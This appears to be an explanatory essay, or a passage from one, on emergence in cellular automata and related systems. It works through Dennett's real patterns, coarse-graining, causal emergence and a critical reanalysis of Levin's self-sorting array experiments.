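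Results for brackets have been inconsistent too. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, reproduced the original gain, but not consistently across model sizes, languages and ways of dividing text into tokens. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, report better scores on some tests at larger scales but do not claim a lower loss on text.

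Lee and colleagues' largest model used about seven times as much computing power as Stern and colleagues' largest, so its gain might persist with better starting values. The smaller experiments give little reason to expect this, because the benefit in them shrank as the amount of text grew.

Stern and colleagues also found that models began to lose their ability to predict automata as soon as training switched to text. Mixing automata into the text throughout training preserved the ability but did not significantly improve the loss on text. A model could lose this ability and still keep a useful mechanism it had learned from automata. Hu and colleagues' findings on attention units suggest that this happens with brackets. Researchers could test it for automata by taking the finished model, switching off the attention units it developed during the warm-up, and measuring how much worse it predicts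 text.

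## Whether the higher-level description adds anything

Nobody needs the word "emergence" to report what happened when researchers trained language models on automata. Rules, weights and test scores are enough. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2007, in the essay *The Futility of Emergence*, that the word usually adds nothing to an explanation. The argument has four steps:

1. People usually define emergence as high-level behaviour that arises from the interaction of many low-level elements. Taken literally, this covers everything larger than a single quark.
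2. A label that fits everything explains nothing in particular. Calling a market crash emergent is like pointing out that it is not a quark.
3. The label leads to no new predictions. Someone who learns that intelligence is emergent expects exactly the same behaviour from minds as before.
4. People nevertheless feel that they have received an explanation, so they stop looking for a mechanism.

Yudkowsky suggests testing a sentence by deleting "emergent" and checking whether any information is lost. He does not object to "emerges from" when a specific model follows. For example, "Rule 90's triangles emerge from the odd entries in Pascal's triangle" passes because anyone can check the connection to Pascal's triangle.

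The first three steps depend on the definition. Bedau's weak emergence does not fit everything, since it excludes Rule 90's triangles. It also predicts that if the centre column of Rule 30 is weakly emergent, nobody will ever find a fast formula for it. The fourth step is a claim about people's habits, and the essay cites no examples of them. A reader who later searched for some found a popular-science author who called emergence magical but then described the simple rules that ants follow.

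### Replies in defence of the word

In the comments on the essay, one reader offered superconductivity (the flow of current without resistance) and ferromagnetism (the magnetism of iron) as perfect examples of emergence. Yudkowsky answered that non-superconductivity and non-ferromagnetism were emergent too, and that this was the problem. Another reader disagreed, arguing that the smaller pieces of a non-superconducting material do not superconduct either, so the whole has no new property.

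Another reader noticed that the two sides meant different things by "non-superconductivity". Yudkowsky is right if it means ordinary conduction, which also arises from simpler parts, but the critic is right if it means only the absence of superconductivity, because then nothing has arisen. The critic's reply answers the first step of the argument, since a word for properties that the parts lack does not apply to everything. But this sense of "emergence" is Bedau's nominal emergence, and knowing that a single atom cannot superconduct does not help predict which metals will.

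Several readers replied that calling something emergent excludes some explanations. People who call the order in a bee colony emergent deny that the queen directs it, and people who call life emergent deny that it needs a designer. This answers the third step, because someone who accepts that the colony's order is emergent will not expect to find the queen commanding the workers. How much the word conveys depends on what the listener already believed. In a cellular automaton, every cell visibly follows the same rule, so there is no leader to exclude. A commenter in *Seq Rerun The Futility of Emergence* argues similarly that everything in the brain results from neurons firing, so calling a mental process emergent is "correct, but unhelpful".

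Other replies redefined "emergence". One reader reserved the word for phase transitions, which require many parts. Another used it for things we know follow from the parts, although we do not know how. Yudkowsky later remarked that each defender gave the word a different meaning.

A critique from 2025 proposed another definition, in which emergence is a cycle. Friction disturbs a stable system, the system settles into a new equilibrium, and that equilibrium becomes the basis for something new, as roads did for postal services. By this definition, the heat and noise of traffic are not emergent. A glider crossing an empty grid would apparently not be emergent either, since nothing disturbs it.

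Such definitions may be useful, but they do not address a complaint about how people already use the word. A commenter made this objection to the 2025 critique, and its author replied that refining a vague concept is better than discarding it. That is reasonable advice, but giving it means conceding that the concept was vague.

The critique also makes an argument that does not depend on the new definition. Eyes have evolved independently in many species and consist of different cells, yet we group them together because of what they do. A list of cells would not show what they have in common. This supports using particular macro descriptions, such as "eye" or "glider", whether or not anyone calls them emergent. It does not yet show that these descriptions capture something in the world and not just an observer's way of looking at it.

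### Patterns that shorten a description

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991), a philosophy paper mainly about whether people really have beliefs, proposes a test for whether a higher-level description adds anything. Its first example is a picture made of ten rows of 90 dots. Along each row, groups of ten black dots alternate with groups of ten white ones, with some dots changed by random errors. A bit map, which lists the colour of every dot, takes 900 bits. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

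Noise lengthens the description but does not necessarily destroy the pattern. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing the positions of all 225 errors takes about ten bits each, which is far more than the bit map. A more efficient code needs only about 900 × H(0.25) = 730 bits, where

H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

is the average number of bits per dot needed to record the errors when their share is e. The pattern is therefore still real. If half the dots are wrong, H is 1 and the saving disappears. Geometry Matters reproduces a similar test by Tyler Millhouse, in which a 65-kilobyte image of a checkerboard compressed to 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and finally 65 kilobytes as the noise increased.

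Dennett then applies the idea to the Game of Life. Suppose a grid of 100 by 100 cells contains ten gliders and nothing else. The bit map takes 10,000 bits, but 18 bits are enough for each glider: 14 for its position, two for its direction and two for its place in the four-step cycle. Until gliders collide, this description also saves an observer from updating 10,000 cells at every step.

The higher-level description can save much more computation than this. Someone could build a chess computer in Life, and an observer who recognised it could predict its next move by looking for a good one, instead of updating a few trillion cells for a few hundred thousand steps.

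### A noisy stream and rival descriptions

A harder test is a glider gun whose stream passes through debris. Suppose observers record whether a glider arrives in each of 1,000 intervals, and 100 gliders are missing. The raw record takes 1,000 bits, but saying that a glider always arrives and listing the exceptions takes about 469, so the pattern is real by Dennett's criterion despite the noise. If the debris destroyed half the gliders at random, the record would contain no pattern by that criterion, even though the gun still fired regularly.

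Now suppose that half of the 100 losses have a simple cause: another periodic pattern destroys every twentieth glider. Two observers could describe the same stream differently:

| Description | Wrong predictions | Length of the exact record |
|---|---|---|
| a glider always arrives | 100 | about 470 bits |
| a glider arrives except in every twentieth interval | 50 | about 280 bits, plus a few for the rule |

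Both descriptions are shorter than the raw record, and both observers could make money by betting on their predictions. The second is more accurate, but it requires discovering the extra regularity and keeping count. Dennett argues that the better choice depends on how much errors matter and how much effort the observer can spare. A third observer could avoid errors by recording every piece of debris and running the Life rule, but would lose the benefit of a shorter description.

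Dennett also describes a more radical disagreement, in which two descriptions predict different outcomes in some cases, each is right about equally often, and there is no way to tell in advance which will be right. He holds that both patterns are then equally real and that no deeper fact decides between them. In Life, the cells always determine what happens in a particular case. Dennett accepts that the lower level has this advantage, but being able to work out each case from the cells does not show which of the two simpler descriptions is correct.

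One weakness of the criterion is that a description can easily be shorter than the bit map. A short program reproduces a million cells of Rule 30, so the rule's apparent noise counts as a real pattern, even for observers who could never find the program. Dennett makes the same point about computers' random-number generators. Critics add that the criterion admits too many patterns, because anyone can divide data into pattern and noise in endlessly many ways.

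A higher-level description of an automaton must do more than shorten the cell-level one to add anything. Gliders are useful mainly because tracking them takes less computation than updating every cell. A stricter test is whether the higher-level description has its own rule that anyone can run without simulating the cells.

### When a summary follows its own rule

Suppose a summary P replaces each block of N cells with a single coarse cell. Let f be the automaton's update rule, applied to the whole row, and g a rule for the coarse cells. The coarse-graining commutes with the rule if, for every configuration a,

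P(fᴺ(a)) = g(P(a)),

where fᴺ means N steps of f. Running the automaton and then summarising the result must give the same row as summarising first and then running the coarse rule. If this holds for one coarse step, it holds for any number of them. A suitable g exists only if blocks with the same summaries always lead to blocks with the same summaries.

Rule 128 is a simple example. A cell becomes black only if it and both its neighbours are black. Divide the row into pairs, and let a coarse cell be black (1) if both cells in the pair are black. With white cells on either side, one row develops as follows:

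```
                   cells                 summary
start              01 11 11 11 10 11     0 1 1 1 0 1
after two steps    00 01 11 10 00 00     0 0 1 0 0 0
```

One step of Rule 128 on the upper summary also gives the lower one, and this works for every row. A pair is black after two steps only if the pair itself and the two cells on each side of it were all black. These six cells make up exactly three pairs, so the coarse rule is also Rule 128.

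Not every summary works. If a coarse cell were black whenever its pair contained at least one black cell, then 11 11 11 and 01 01 01 would have the same summary. After two steps the middle pair is black in one case and white in the other, so no coarse rule could predict both results correctly.

### Coarse versions of the elementary rules

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for summaries of this kind for all 256 elementary rules and found them for 240. Some of the coarse rules are much simpler than the originals, but others are not:

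| Rule | What a coarse cell records | Coarse rule |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | whether a pair has an odd number of black cells | 90 |
| 105 | whether the two cells of a pair are the same | 150 |
| 146 | whether three cells are all black | 128 |
| 110 | whether five cells are exactly 01010 | 0 (every cell turns white) |
| 184 | how many of two road places hold a car | a rule with three states |

Rule 146 is the most striking of these because it produces patterns that look random. Under this rule, a cell becomes black if its neighbourhood is 111, 100 or 001. Three adjacent cells can all be black only if they and the cells on either side were all black one step earlier. If the middle cell's neighbourhood had been 100, the left cell's would have been 010 or 110, and the left cell would now be white. By symmetry, the middle cell's neighbourhood can't have been 001 either. It must have been 111, which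 means the other two cells' neighbourhoods must also have been 111. Over three steps, a block of three is black only if it and the blocks on both sides were entirely black, so the blocks follow Rule 128.

The coarse rule is exact, but it soon describes little, because the summary becomes almost completely white while the cells remain irregular. In a random row, one in eight blocks of three cells is entirely black. That share falls to one in 512 after one coarse step and one in 32,768 after two.

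The coarse version of Rule 110 is even more trivial. The sequence 01010 can appear in the starting row, but the rule never produces it, so the coarse version correctly predicts only that the sequence will not appear in later rows. The coarse version of Rule 184 is more useful because it distinguishes empty road, free-flowing traffic and jams.

In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld distinguish two kinds of lost information. Irrelevant information concerns differences that the automaton itself would erase. A summary of Rule 110 in 12-cell blocks can therefore leave out 1,131 of the 4,096 possible blocks and still represent all the long-term behaviour. Relevant information concerns differences that continue to affect the cells but never show up in the summary. Under Rule 146, the effects of changing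 a single cell can spread without limit while the coarse row stays the same. A summary can turn a complicated rule into a simple one only by discarding relevant information.

A universal automaton can also have a predictable summary that is less trivial than Rule 110's. Israeli and Goldenfeld took a 14-state automaton that can simulate any other automaton, and filled the unused entries in its rule table so that cells keep their state. They found a four-state summary in which nothing ever changes. The summary includes several kinds of lasting structure but leaves out the more complicated activity around them.

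They conclude that irreducibility is a poor measure of physical complexity, since physicists usually want only coarse information. The result is compatible with Bedau's definition because that definition applies to properties, not to whole systems. For example, the disappearance of solid black blocks under Rule 146 has a short derivation, even if the exact arrangement of cells does not.

The 16 rules without a known summary are 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and the versions with black and white swapped. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that their search failed for lack of computing power. There are 65,536 ways to assign black or white to the possible blocks of four cells, but more than four billion for blocks of five. *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (2020) addresses this search problem.

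They also argue that almost every automaton has a summary at a large enough scale. The rule table for large blocks is enormous, but it follows from the original small table, so it contains many regularities that a summary can be based on. They support this with experiments on thousands of rules, not with a proof. Many of the summaries they count are as trivial as Rule 110's.

### Computational closure

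An exact coarse rule is too much to ask of a system with random events. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, extend the idea to such systems by comparing macro levels to software. When a program computes c = a + b, the result depends on a and b but not on the individual electrons in the computer. They define three ways in which a macro level can be self-contained:

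- **Informational closure:** the macro history predicts the macro future as well as the full micro history does.
- **Causal closure:** every difference between micro histories that matters for the macro future is visible in the macro history.
- **Computational closure:** the simplest machine that predicts the macro level is a coarse-grained version of the simplest machine that predicts the micro level.

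Each state of such a machine is the set of all histories that lead to the same predictions about the future, and new data move the machine from state to state. Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent. For summaries of the present configuration, both imply computational closure, but the reverse does not hold.

One example is the version of the Hopfield network used by Rosas and colleagues, in which all units update at once, with some randomness, and each unit also has a connection to itself. A unit's input then depends only on how well the current configuration matches each stored memory. With 1,000 units and five memories, the five measures of match are enough to predict the next five as well as one could from the states of all 1,000 units. The calculation is also shorter, because units that have the same state as each other in every memory always receive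 the same input, so there are at most 2⁵ = 32 groups to consider.

A macro level can be informationally closed without being interesting. A part of a system that is pure noise, for example, is closed because nothing at any level helps to predict it. Rosas and colleagues therefore compare the machines as well. On a ring of cells, Rule 150 preserves the parity of the number of black cells (whether it is odd or even), because each black cell contributes to three new cells. The parity therefore stores one bit about the starting row. Under Rule 60, each black cell contributes to two new cells, so the number is always even after the first step and its parity stores nothing about the starting row.

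The method is hard to apply to large systems because researchers must estimate the machines from data, and the machines can have a vast number of states. The review *Emergence* (2025) says it is unclear how closure relates to novelty, which many people consider essential to emergence. Rule 128 illustrates the problem because its coarse level is closed but only repeats the original rule at a larger scale.

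### From prediction to causes

A coarse-graining commutes if the equation holds for every configuration, regardless of anyone's interests or surprise. People choose which summary to use, but whether it works depends on the automaton. A summary's success at compression and prediction is therefore an objective fact, which answers the objection that macro descriptions predict nothing.

The original rule and the choice of summary completely determine the coarse rule, so the existence of a coarse rule does not show that the macro level has new causal powers. To turn a coarse cell black in Rule 146, someone has to turn three ordinary cells black, and Rule 146 already determines everything that happens next.

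Dennett would object that finding a predictive pattern of this kind is finding a causal power, because changing the pattern makes a testable difference. His example is a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window, which attracts more people in New York than in Tokyo. The sign's meaning to passers-by predicts the size of the crowd better than its typography does. Rosas and colleagues similarly describe a closed macro level as causing its own future.

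Both count something as a cause if a difference in it makes a difference to the outcome, and macro causes in that sense are common. But the sign's meaning need not have any effect beyond those of light, eyes and brains. Some theories of causal emergence claim that the macro level does contribute something extra. That claim needs further argument, because a macro description can be shorter without the macro level adding anything.

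## Whether the higher level has causes of its own

In the Game of Life, a glider that hits a block (a square of four live cells) at the right point destroys both the block and itself. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim devised an argument, mainly about the mind and the body, that casts doubt even on the seemingly obvious claim that the glider caused the block to disappear.

### The exclusion argument

Applied to the glider, the argument shows that five plausible claims cannot all be true:

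1. The glider depends on the cells, since no grid can gain or lose a glider without some difference in its cells.
2. The glider is nevertheless distinct from the cells and not just another name for them.
3. Every change in a cell has a sufficient cause at the level of cells.
4. An event with one sufficient cause does not have a second, separate one, except by rare coincidence.
5. The glider causes the block's cells to die.

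In Life, the third claim is certainly true. Each cell of a block touches the other three, so it survives. The first of them to die must have gained a fourth live neighbour, and the rule kills any live cell with four or more. We can work out this step and every later one without the concept of a glider. If the glider is something distinct from its cells, there is nothing left for it to cause, and the fifth claim is false.

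Bedau reports two related worries from Kim. A whole that acts on its own parts seems to alter the conditions it arises from, which looks circular. And if the whole changed what its parts would otherwise have done, it would break the laws that govern them.

### Causes made of smaller causes

Bedau rejects the second claim. In his example, a glider gun fires every 46 steps, and one cell in the gliders' path, "cell 17", is repeatedly live for four steps and then dead for 42. The gun causes this rhythm, so a large pattern affects a single cell, which is downward causation. But the gun is only an arrangement of cells, and its effect is their combined effect over many steps. Causes can compete only if they are distinct, so the gun does not compete with its cells. It also breaks no rule. The causation is not circular, because the gun affects only later states of cells, not the states that currently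 make it up.

This lets the glider count as a cause, but gives it no power beyond that of its cells. Bedau accepts this limit and claims a further kind of autonomy only for some patterns. Suppose two grids each send out six evenly spaced gliders. In one, the gliders happen to come from a mess of debris, and the histories of the individual cells fully explain them. In the other, they come from a gun. If something had destroyed the first six gliders, the gun would have sent out six more, and a gun of a different design would have produced the same result. The cell histories leave out these facts. Bedau concludes that the gun belongs to an objective macro structure, and that its autonomy is "ontological, not merely epistemological".

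The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that regularities in Life are only logical or mathematical constructions out of the regularities of cells. Bedau replies that the cell arrangements that count as guns are as varied as the physical states that underlie any category in biology or psychology. This variety is a good reason not to replace "gun" with a list of cells, but it does not give guns an additional power, since anyone can check from the Life rule that each arrangement fires.

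Carl Craver, a philosopher who studies mechanisms in biology, distrusts the word "emergence" because he worries that it separates a mechanism from its parts and suggests powers that their organisation does not explain. A mechanism can do things that none of its parts can do alone, as a lawnmower can cut grass though its spark plug cannot. But it cannot do anything that its parts, properly organised and interacting, cannot do. In Craver's view, "downward causation" is a misleading abbreviation for two ordinary facts, that the gun consists of certain cells and that earlier states of those cells cause later states of cell 17. Craver and Bedau hardly disagree about what happens on the grid, only about whether this vocabulary does harm.

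### Choosing what to change

Another defence of macro causes refines Dennett's idea that a cause makes a difference. In Judea Pearl and James Woodward's interventionist theory, roughly, X causes Y if changing X, without disturbing Y by some other route, would change Y. The best variable to name as a cause of Y is then one whose changes reliably make a difference to Y.

Rule 184, the traffic automaton, gives an exact example. On a ring of 100 places with 40 cars, every car eventually moves at every step. With 60 cars, only 40 can move at each step, so the average speed falls to two thirds. Moving a car to a different empty place does not change these long-run figures, but adding or removing cars can. Making traffic faster therefore requires changing the number of cars, and most of the details in a complete list of their positions make no difference.

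Not every macro variable works this well. In Life, five live cells can form a glider or an R-pentomino, while five isolated cells die at once. Setting the number of live cells to five therefore has no definite effect.

Changing the number of cars requires changing cells, as with the coarse cells of Rule 146. Interventionism therefore shows only that the macro variable can be the right one to manipulate, and it does not raise Kim's problem again.

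### Causal emergence

In 2013 Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi argued that a macro level can have more causal power than the micro level beneath it, and proposed a way to measure this. They called the result causal emergence. Their measure, effective information, imagines an experimenter who puts a system into each of its states equally often. It is the average number of bits that the system's next state reveals about the state the experimenter chose:

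EI = H(next state) − H(next state, given the chosen state),

where H is the uncertainty in bits, −Σ p log₂ p.

Suppose a system has four states. From states 1, 2 and 3 it moves at random to any of those three, while state 4 always leads to itself:

| | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| from 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| from 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
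| from 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the experimenter chooses all four states equally often, all four are also equally common at the next step, so the first term is 2 bits. In three quarters of the trials, three outcomes remain possible, with an uncertainty of log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, so the second term is 1.19 bits. The effective information is therefore 0.81 bits. If we treat states 1, 2 and 3 as a single state, A, then A always leads to A and 4 always leads to 4. This macro-level description has 1 bit of effective information, more than the four-state description.

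The effect can also occur without chance. If states 1, 2 and 3 all led to state 1 with certainty, the four-state description would again have 0.81 bits and the grouped description 1 bit. Most cellular automata similarly turn some different rows into the same row. But Rule 15 only shifts a row and swaps its colours, so each row has exactly one predecessor. On a ring of N cells, its effective information is N bits, and no grouping can raise it.

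### Gliders and shoving networks

*Detecting emergent processes in cellular automata with excess information* (Balduzzi, 2011) had already applied a related measure to automata. The measure is the information that a single outcome carries about its causes. In a deterministic system, this is the logarithm of the ratio of all possible inputs to those that lead to the outcome. In Life, 140 of the 512 possible neighbourhoods lead to a live cell, so a live cell carries log₂(512/140) = 1.87 bits about the previous step, while a dead cell carries only 0.46 bits.

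Balduzzi measured how much information a three-by-three square containing a glider gave about a square of the same size 20 steps earlier. It gave the most when the earlier square lay exactly on the glider's path. The further apart the squares were, the fewer of the 512 patterns in the earlier one had distinguishable effects on the later one. Eventually the patterns fell into only five classes, one for each of the glider's four phases and one for everything that never reached the later square.

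A second quantity, excess information, is what the parts of a group reveal together minus what they reveal separately. It was positive for gliders and zero for a group of two squares too far apart to interact. It was negative for blank areas, because their cells repeat the same information.

Balduzzi connected two Hopfield networks of eight units each, A and B, with A influencing B but not the reverse. A settled into one memory and then pushed B out of another. At the decisive step, B's new state carried 6.89 of a possible 8 bits about A, compared with 0.31 once both had settled. Excess information was negative for whole networks in every case, so Balduzzi does not count settled memories, Hopfield's own example of an emergent ability, as emergent and considers the transitions more interesting. Balduzzi calls the definition provisional because it rests on a small fraction of the possible groupings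 in two kinds of system.

### What the extra bits measure

Hoel's comparison uses different interventions at the two levels. Choosing each of the four states equally often puts the system in group A three quarters of the time, while choosing each of the two groups equally often puts it there half the time. The experimenter could match the interventions by also putting the system in group A half the time at the lower level, choosing states 1, 2 and 3 a sixth of the time each and state 4 half the time. The first term is then 1.79 bits and the second 0.79, so the four-state description also has exactly 1 bit. With matched interventions, grouping can never increase the information, because the full states already contain everything in the summary.

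In 2017 Hoel compared a macro description to a code that uses a noisy telephone line at its full capacity. On this reading, grouping helps an experimenter identify the most informative interventions, but the same interventions are available at the micro level.

The result also depends on the grouping. Putting states 1 and 2 in one group and 3 and 4 in the other gives only 0.08 bits. Hoel's method looks for the grouping with the highest value. This is easy for four states, which can be grouped in only 15 ways, but a ring of ten two-state cells has 1,024 states, which can be grouped in far too many ways to try them all.

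It is also doubtful that the measure captures causal power. Someone who knows which of the four states the system is in can predict the next group perfectly. The four-state description scores lower only because it also distinguishes between three interchangeable states, and which of those comes next is random. Grouping them removes that noise but doesn't enable the system to do anything new.

Hoel's revision, *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), no longer looks for a single winning level. It scores how reliably each state leads to one outcome and how specific that outcome is to the state, then credits each level with what it adds to the finer levels below it. In the example, with all states at a level weighted equally, such a score is the effective information divided by its maximum:

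| Level | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| four separate states | 0.41 | |
| states 1 and 2 grouped | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| states 1, 2 and 3 grouped | 1.00 | 0.42 |

Hoel treats a system as more complex if its causal contributions are spread more widely across levels.

This score holds up better against the first objection. With matched interventions, the four separate states would have 1 bit out of a possible 2, a score of 0.5, which is still below 1. But the whole difference now comes from dividing by the number of bits needed to tell the states apart. Distinguishing states 1, 2 and 3 takes extra bits but makes no difference to what happens, which is a reason to prefer the groups, much as one would prefer the number of cars to a list of their positions.

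### Numbers that sort themselves

Michael Levin, the biologist whose letter to Mordvintsev led to neural cellular automata, makes a far stronger claim: some abilities of simple systems are not accounted for by their algorithms. Part of the evidence comes from Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*. A sorting algorithm normally has a central controller that puts a list of numbers in order. The researchers instead gave each number, or cell, a rule of its own:

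- **Bubble:** the cell swaps with its left neighbour if that neighbour is larger, or with its right neighbour if that one is smaller.
- **Insertion:** the cell swaps with its left neighbour if that neighbour is larger, but only once all the cells to its left are in order.
- **Selection:** the cell's target is at first the leftmost place. It swaps with the cell there if that cell is larger. If that cell is smaller, the target moves one place to the right.

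Arrays of 100 cells sorted themselves completely under each rule. Zhang and colleagues then "froze" some cells so that they could not start a swap, and in some tests other cells could not move them either. The self-sorting arrays ended with fewer errors than the centrally controlled versions.

Zhang and colleagues also report "delayed gratification", a temporary loss of order followed by a larger gain. Their index divides the net gain by the size of the loss. For the bubble rule, the average index rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.37 with three, and for the insertion rule it rose from 1.10 to 1.19. They interpret this as the ability to go around a defect, although no cell checks whether the sorting is making progress.

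### Do the cells take detours?

The apparent detours depend on how one measures order. Zhang and colleagues count the cells that are in order relative to their left neighbour. Another measure counts all pairs of cells, neighbours or not, that are in the wrong order. Here are four cells sorting themselves with nothing in their way:

| Row | Cells smaller than their left neighbour | Pairs in the wrong order |
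|---|---|---|
| 3 4 1 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 1 4 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 3 4 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 3 2 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 2 3 4 | 0 | 0 |

The opening swap is a step backwards by the first count, but every swap is progress by the second. Under the bubble and insertion rules, every swap improves the second count, because swapping two neighbours corrects that pair and leaves the order of every other pair unchanged. By that count, these cells never move away from the sorted order, however many of them are frozen. Frozen cells can change which swaps happen and when, and so how far the first count dips.

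The published numbers fit this explanation. A random row of 100 cells has on average 100 × 99 / 4 = 2,475 pairs in the wrong order, and each swap corrects exactly one. Real detours would have taken extra swaps, but the bubble arrays averaged 2,449 swaps, the insertion arrays 2,483 and mixtures of the two 2,476.

Bubble cells cannot get past an immovable frozen cell at all, since they swap only with their neighbours. The frozen cells therefore divide the row into stretches that sort themselves separately, and errors can occur only next to a frozen cell. If there are L cells in the stretch to its left, the chance that at least one of them is larger is L/(L + 1), and the same reasoning applies on the right. Averaging over all positions in a row of 100 gives the expected number of errors:

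| Immovable frozen cells | Errors expected from the rule | Errors in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.90 | 1.91 |
| 2 | 3.67 | 3.72 |
| 3 | 5.35 | 5.37 |

Selection cells can pass a frozen cell because their rule lets them swap at a distance. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a cell with the value 3 cannot enter the third place, so it takes the fourth. The published rule moves a cell's target only when the cell there has a smaller value, so the program presumably also moves the target when the cell there is frozen. If so, the detour is an instruction in the program. Delayed gratification also did not clearly increase in the selection arrays as the number of frozen cells rose.

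### Why similar cells cluster

Zhang and colleagues were more surprised by mixed arrays, in which each cell received one of two rules at random. No cell could detect its own type or its neighbour's. At first, about half of all neighbouring cells had the same type. This share rose during sorting, then returned to about half because the sorted order does not depend on type. The researchers also ran controls in which cells had two labels but all followed the same rule.

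| Mixture | Highest share of like neighbours | Highest share in the control |
|---|---|---|
| bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 |

The controls exceed 0.5 because their values are the highest points of fluctuating curves. The real effect is therefore 4 to 12 percentage points, smaller than the difference from 0.5.

Six cells are enough to show how clusters can form and dissolve. In the following run, b marks a bubble cell and s a selection cell:

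```
                           row                  like neighbours
start                      4b 5s 2b 1s 6b 3s    0 of 5
1 jumps to first place     1s 5s 2b 4b 6b 3s    3 of 5
3 jumps to second place    1s 3s 2b 4b 6b 5s    3 of 5
2 moves one place left     1s 2b 3s 4b 6b 5s    1 of 5
6 and 5 swap               1s 2b 3s 4b 5s 6b    0 of 5
```

Selection cells can jump straight to the left end, while bubble cells move one place at a time. The jumps gather selection cells at the front and leave bubble cells together behind them, until the slower moves separate them again.

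Zhang and colleagues tested a similar explanation, based on differences in speed, by using each value from 1 to 10 ten times. Cells with equal values can stay in any order, so the final sorting need not break up the clusters. The two mixtures that included selection cells stayed clustered, with final shares of 0.65 and 0.70. In the mixture of bubble and insertion cells, which need about the same number of swaps, clustering peaked early. The researchers concluded that differences in speed could explain the result. The small effect in the bubble and insertion mixture may come from timing, since insertion cells must wait until everything to their left is in order. Making bubble cells wait just as long would test this.

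In *Karl Friston, Adam Goldstein, and Michael Levin discuss active inference and algorithms*, from the Thoughtforms Life Podcast, Levin suggested another possibility, that cells might in effect prefer neighbours of their own type because these are more predictable. Friston, a neuroscientist, proposed looking for an energy function that the swaps reduce, as in a Hopfield network. One candidate is the number of pairs in the wrong order. Every bubble or insertion swap lowers it, and so does a selection cell's jump to the left past a larger cell. This number does not depend on the cells' types, so the sorting can be explained without any preference for similar neighbours.

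### Patterns from outside the physical world

The 2024 paper acknowledges that "there is no magic here" and that everything in the arrays follows from the rules. Its more modest claim is that such behaviour is hard to predict and may require concepts from behavioural science. Levin has since gone much further. His Substack post *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness* proposes that non-physical patterns enter, or "ingress" into, physical systems and affect what they do, and it cites the sorting arrays as a case in a very simple system.

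Levin's reasons come mostly from mathematics. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Michael Levin* gives the example of cicadas that emerge every 13 or 17 years, which makes it harder for predators with shorter cycles to match them. This works because 13 and 17 are prime, which no change to the physical world could alter. Similarly, if evolution needed a particular triangle and had found two of its angles, geometry would determine the third, so evolution would not have to search for it. Levin thinks that calling such things emergent often means only that they surprised somebody, and leaves researchers with a list of curiosities. He prefers to assume that the patterns form a structured space that researchers can map through experiments.

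Levin's complaint about the word resembles Yudkowsky's, and he is right that a mathematical fact can be the best explanation of a physical one. For example, the average of 2,475 swaps does not depend on what the cells are made of. Whether the fact is also a cause depends on the definition. Under Levin's first definition, A causes B if A is the most insightful explanation of why B happened and not something else. Under his second, A causes B if changing A would have changed B. Prime numbers may satisfy the first, but then "cause" means little more than "explanation". The second is difficult for Levin's view because he also insists that nobody can change mathematical facts, so no experiment could show what would happen if they were different.

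*Constraint, Not Ingression* (2026) argues that patterns recur in different materials because similar constraints apply to them, and that mathematics describes these constraints without acting on anything. In the forum post *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, vladiim relays a narrower criticism from Brett Hall's podcast, that giving each number its own rule creates a new system, so the results reveal nothing hidden in the old algorithm. The criticism is correct for clustering, since a classical algorithm has no cell types to mix. It does not apply to the temporary losses of order, which Zhang and colleagues also found in the centrally controlled versions. Few people would have thought to look for this behaviour in familiar algorithms, so finding it is a good argument for testing simple systems instead of assuming that their designers know everything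 the systems do.

Levin now wants to compare the effort that goes into building such systems with what they can do, to measure how much of their ability that effort doesn't account for. This could show how much a short rule produces, but producing a lot is not evidence of an outside influence. Rule 90's endless triangles, for example, all follow from its table and the starting row. Evidence for ingression would have to be something an array does that its rules, starting row and order of moves do not determine.
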